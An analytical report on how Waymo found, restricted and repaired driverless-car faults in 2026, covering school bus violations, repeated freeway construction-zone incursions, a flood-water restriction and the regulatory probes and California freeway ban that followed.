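A violation on 12 January 2026 had a different immediate cause. Just before 8 a.m., an empty Waymo car in Austin was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus picking up students on the other side of the road. It then sent a question to a remote assistant in Novi, Michigan, an employee who advises the cars from a distance: "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives this preliminary account.

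Six vehicles passed the bus during that stop, and the other five were ordinary passenger vehicles. There was no crash.

In a simulation that contained only the driving software, this encounter would probably have been scored as a success, because the car stopped and requested the assistant's help before it moved. To reproduce the failure, engineers would have to simulate the assistant, what the assistant's screen showed and the chance of a wrong answer. They would also have to decide whether a car that detects flashing lights should follow an answer that there are none. The NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause or published what the assistant could see.

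The January case also means that a count of violations after 17 November doesn't directly measure how well the hotfix worked. The hotfix could have worked exactly as designed and still left the cars vulnerable to an assistant's mistake. For a child getting on the bus, a violation is about as dangerous whether the software or an assistant caused it.

### NHTSA's second investigation

On 6 November 2026, 354 days after Waymo finished installing the hotfix, NHTSA opened a new investigation into 2,895 Waymo vehicles. The investigation is a recall query, which examines whether a recall fixed the defect. NHTSA said that most of the incidents it had identified came after Waymo completed the remedy, and that it would investigate why they happened, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026).

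That is strong evidence that violations continued, but the hotfix may still have reduced them. Waymo's cars had the fault for about nine weeks before the hotfix reached every car, and the period afterwards may be much longer. Suppose there were 20 incidents in those nine weeks and 30 in the following 36 school weeks. Most would have come after the fix, yet the weekly rate would have fallen by more than 60%. The rate per mile would have fallen further, because the fleet was growing. NHTSA has the numbers to check this, but its public notice marks the manufacturer's count and the total as confidential, as Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) points out.

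Waymo replied that it had made "significant improvements" around school buses and had received no citations since March. If that is right, its later changes may have worked where the hotfix fell short. But a violation leads to a citation only if somebody records it and the authorities act on it, and the first known case in September 2025 led to none. The eight months since March also include the summer holiday, when few school buses run, so the lack of citations is weaker evidence of a fix than it would be for a fault that could appear all year.

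No child is known to have been hurt in the school bus incidents, and Waymo's recall filing reports no collisions from the fault. The filing mentions 12 citations and one earlier event, which are too few to show that collisions are rare. With 95% confidence, 13 events without a collision show only that fewer than about one in five such events ends in a collision. NHTSA and the NTSB are separately investigating a January 2026 case in which a Waymo car hit a child near a school in Santa Monica.

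### Closed freeway lanes

Waymo found and repaired the freeway fault more than once. On 11 April 2026 a Waymo car in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs into a planned construction zone, and on 19 April five more cars did the same. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), its Field Safety Committee started reviewing them on 20 April. The committee restricted freeway driving until the company had introduced measures that included better awareness of closures.

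On 18 May, four weeks after that first review, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones marking a closed lane and into lanes with active construction. The committee restricted freeway driving again the next day. This time it wanted engineers to find and address the root causes before it lifted the restriction.

Waymo decided on a recall on 8 June and began installing new software on 16 June. The software was meant to recognise construction zones better, give them more weight relative to other hazards, and slow the car if it might already be inside one. Waymo also changed its procedures so remote assistants could do more to help a car that had entered a zone. It began resuming freeway service on 25 June, 37 days after the second restriction, and every driverless car had the software by 29 June.

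The incidents resumed in the autumn. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that Waymo's second freeway recall lists eight between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November. On 5 November, three cars entered an active closure on Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day, a car on Interstate 280 tried to pass police vehicles that were deliberately holding back traffic. Potter, in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, describes footage of an officer swerving in front of the car to slow it down.

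On 11 November the California DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. It called their operation there "an imminent hazard to public safety" and noted that the Route 101 incursion had happened despite earlier restrictions and corrective action. Before the cars can return, Waymo must provide sufficient evidence that they can detect and respond safely to construction zones and emergency vehicles, according to ABC News' *Waymo driverless cars barred from California freeways following series of troubling incidents* (2026).

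Waymo then stopped freeway rides in its other markets. It called the episodes "largely isolated incidents" and said nobody had been hurt. On 19 November it filed the second freeway recall, which covers 4,488 vehicles. It reported no collisions or injuries from the closed-lane incidents and said it was still developing the remedy, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). The remedy was still in development on 30 November. The first freeway filing also lists no collisions, but it does not state that there were none.

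Another recall filed on the same day did follow a collision. A Waymo car had obeyed an officer directing traffic at an intersection, but something then briefly blocked its view of the officer. Waymo finished the software update for that fault on 6 November, almost two weeks before filing the recall.

The closure incidents tend to come in groups. Five cars made the mistake in Phoenix on one day, seven in the Bay Area on another, and three on Route 101. This is expected because every car in the fleet runs the same software, so whatever confuses one car at a closure is likely to confuse the next, whereas when a human driver misreads the cones, the drivers behind usually read them correctly.

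Grouping also makes it harder to judge whether a repair has worked. The published list of later incidents has none for the first 98 days after freeway service resumed, then 11 in the next 40 days. If incidents were independent and equally likely throughout, the chance that all 11 would fall in those last 40 days would be about one in a million. If the 11 incidents happened at only four closures, the chance is much higher, but still less than 1%. Unless the list leaves out earlier incidents, something probably changed in the autumn, perhaps a new release, more roadworks or more freeway driving.

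### Limiting the cars before repairing the software

Waymo responded fastest when it restricted where its cars could drive. On 20 April 2026 an empty car on a 40-mile-per-hour road detected flood water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down, and drove in anyway. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) dates the first restrictions to the same day. The company used weather-related controls and map changes to keep its cars out of more of the conditions in which they might meet a flooded, higher-speed road. It was still working on a permanent remedy when it filed the report on 6 May.

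Engineers can impose a restriction like this without understanding the fault. They need to know only where and when it can occur, so they can act after one event instead of waiting for several. Waymo took the same approach when it suspended freeway service, but for the school bus problem it relied on the hotfix and kept driving.

While its driverless cars are off the freeways, Waymo loses rides and evidence about how the software handles closures there. It is still testing on freeways with specialists behind the wheel, which is safer, but a smaller supervised fleet will meet fewer closures, and takeovers will hide some of the software's mistakes.

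### Where the time went

The table splits the delay in removing each fault into the steps described earlier, from exposure to deployment, plus the time it took to find out that the repair was incomplete.

| Delay | School buses | Freeway closures |
|---|---|---|
| Until the fault appeared | 33 days after the release date, and about a week after broad deployment | Unknown, because the filing does not link it to one release |
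| Until Waymo noticed a pattern | Between 9 and 38 days after the first known case | 9 days from the first event to a review in Phoenix, and 1 day in the Bay Area |
| Until every car had the repair | 18 days after the decision to deploy it | 41 days after the May restriction |
| Until later incidents showed a remaining problem | At most 56 days to a dated violation, and 354 to NHTSA's second investigation | 98 days from the return to freeways to the first listed incident, and 139 to California's ban |

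Writing the software faster would have helped only a little with the school buses. If Waymo had started installing the hotfix on the day it made the decision, every car would have had it six days earlier. Recognising the pattern sooner could have saved more time. Waymo's monitoring had recorded an example on 22 September, but the company took up to 38 days to connect it with others and decide what to do. A rule to investigate the latest release whenever a car passed an extended stop arm might have shortened that delay considerably.

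For both faults, finding out whether the repair had worked took the longest. Engineers can replay a known failure in an hour and see whether the new software avoids it. But Waymo had to wait for its cars to encounter another bus, or a closure with its cones arranged differently, to find out whether the software handled those too.

### What the filings leave unexplained

The recall filings don't describe the simulated tests that Waymo ran before the August release, the hotfix or the June update, so they can't show why testing before release failed to stop either fault. Several explanations fit the public information.

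Waymo may have had no scenario in which a car waiting for a school bus also appeared to be in its way. It may have had one that gave a false pass because the simulated bus or traffic did not trigger the mistaken prediction. The test might have checked only that the car stopped, not that it stayed stopped. Or the test may have caught the problem and someone misjudged how serious it was.

Waymo's engineers could distinguish between some of these explanations by replaying the log of 22 September. If the August release drives on in re-simulation as it did on the road, the simulator can reproduce the fault, and the company either lacked the right test or did not act on its result. If the simulated car waits for the bus, the simulator is missing something that mattered. Running the previous release on the same log would show whether the change in prediction was enough to cause the mistake.

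In its freeway filing, Waymo attributes the Bay Area incidents to cars giving too much weight to avoiding other hazards "and/or" failing to recognise the construction zone, which leaves unclear whether one fault or both were responsible. The two faults need different tests, because a simulation that gave the planner a correct list of cones would hide a failure to detect them, as with Kodiak's truck.

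NHTSA has asked Waymo for much of the missing information about school buses. In *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), sent on 3 December, NHTSA told Waymo to describe every relevant test and simulation, including its dates, measures and findings. It also asked which software version each car was running at the time of an incident, how many stopped school buses each car had encountered, and what role remote assistants played. This information would make it possible to compare violation rates before and after the hotfix, and might show whether Waymo had tested the situation at all. But Waymo could ask NHTSA to keep its answers confidential.
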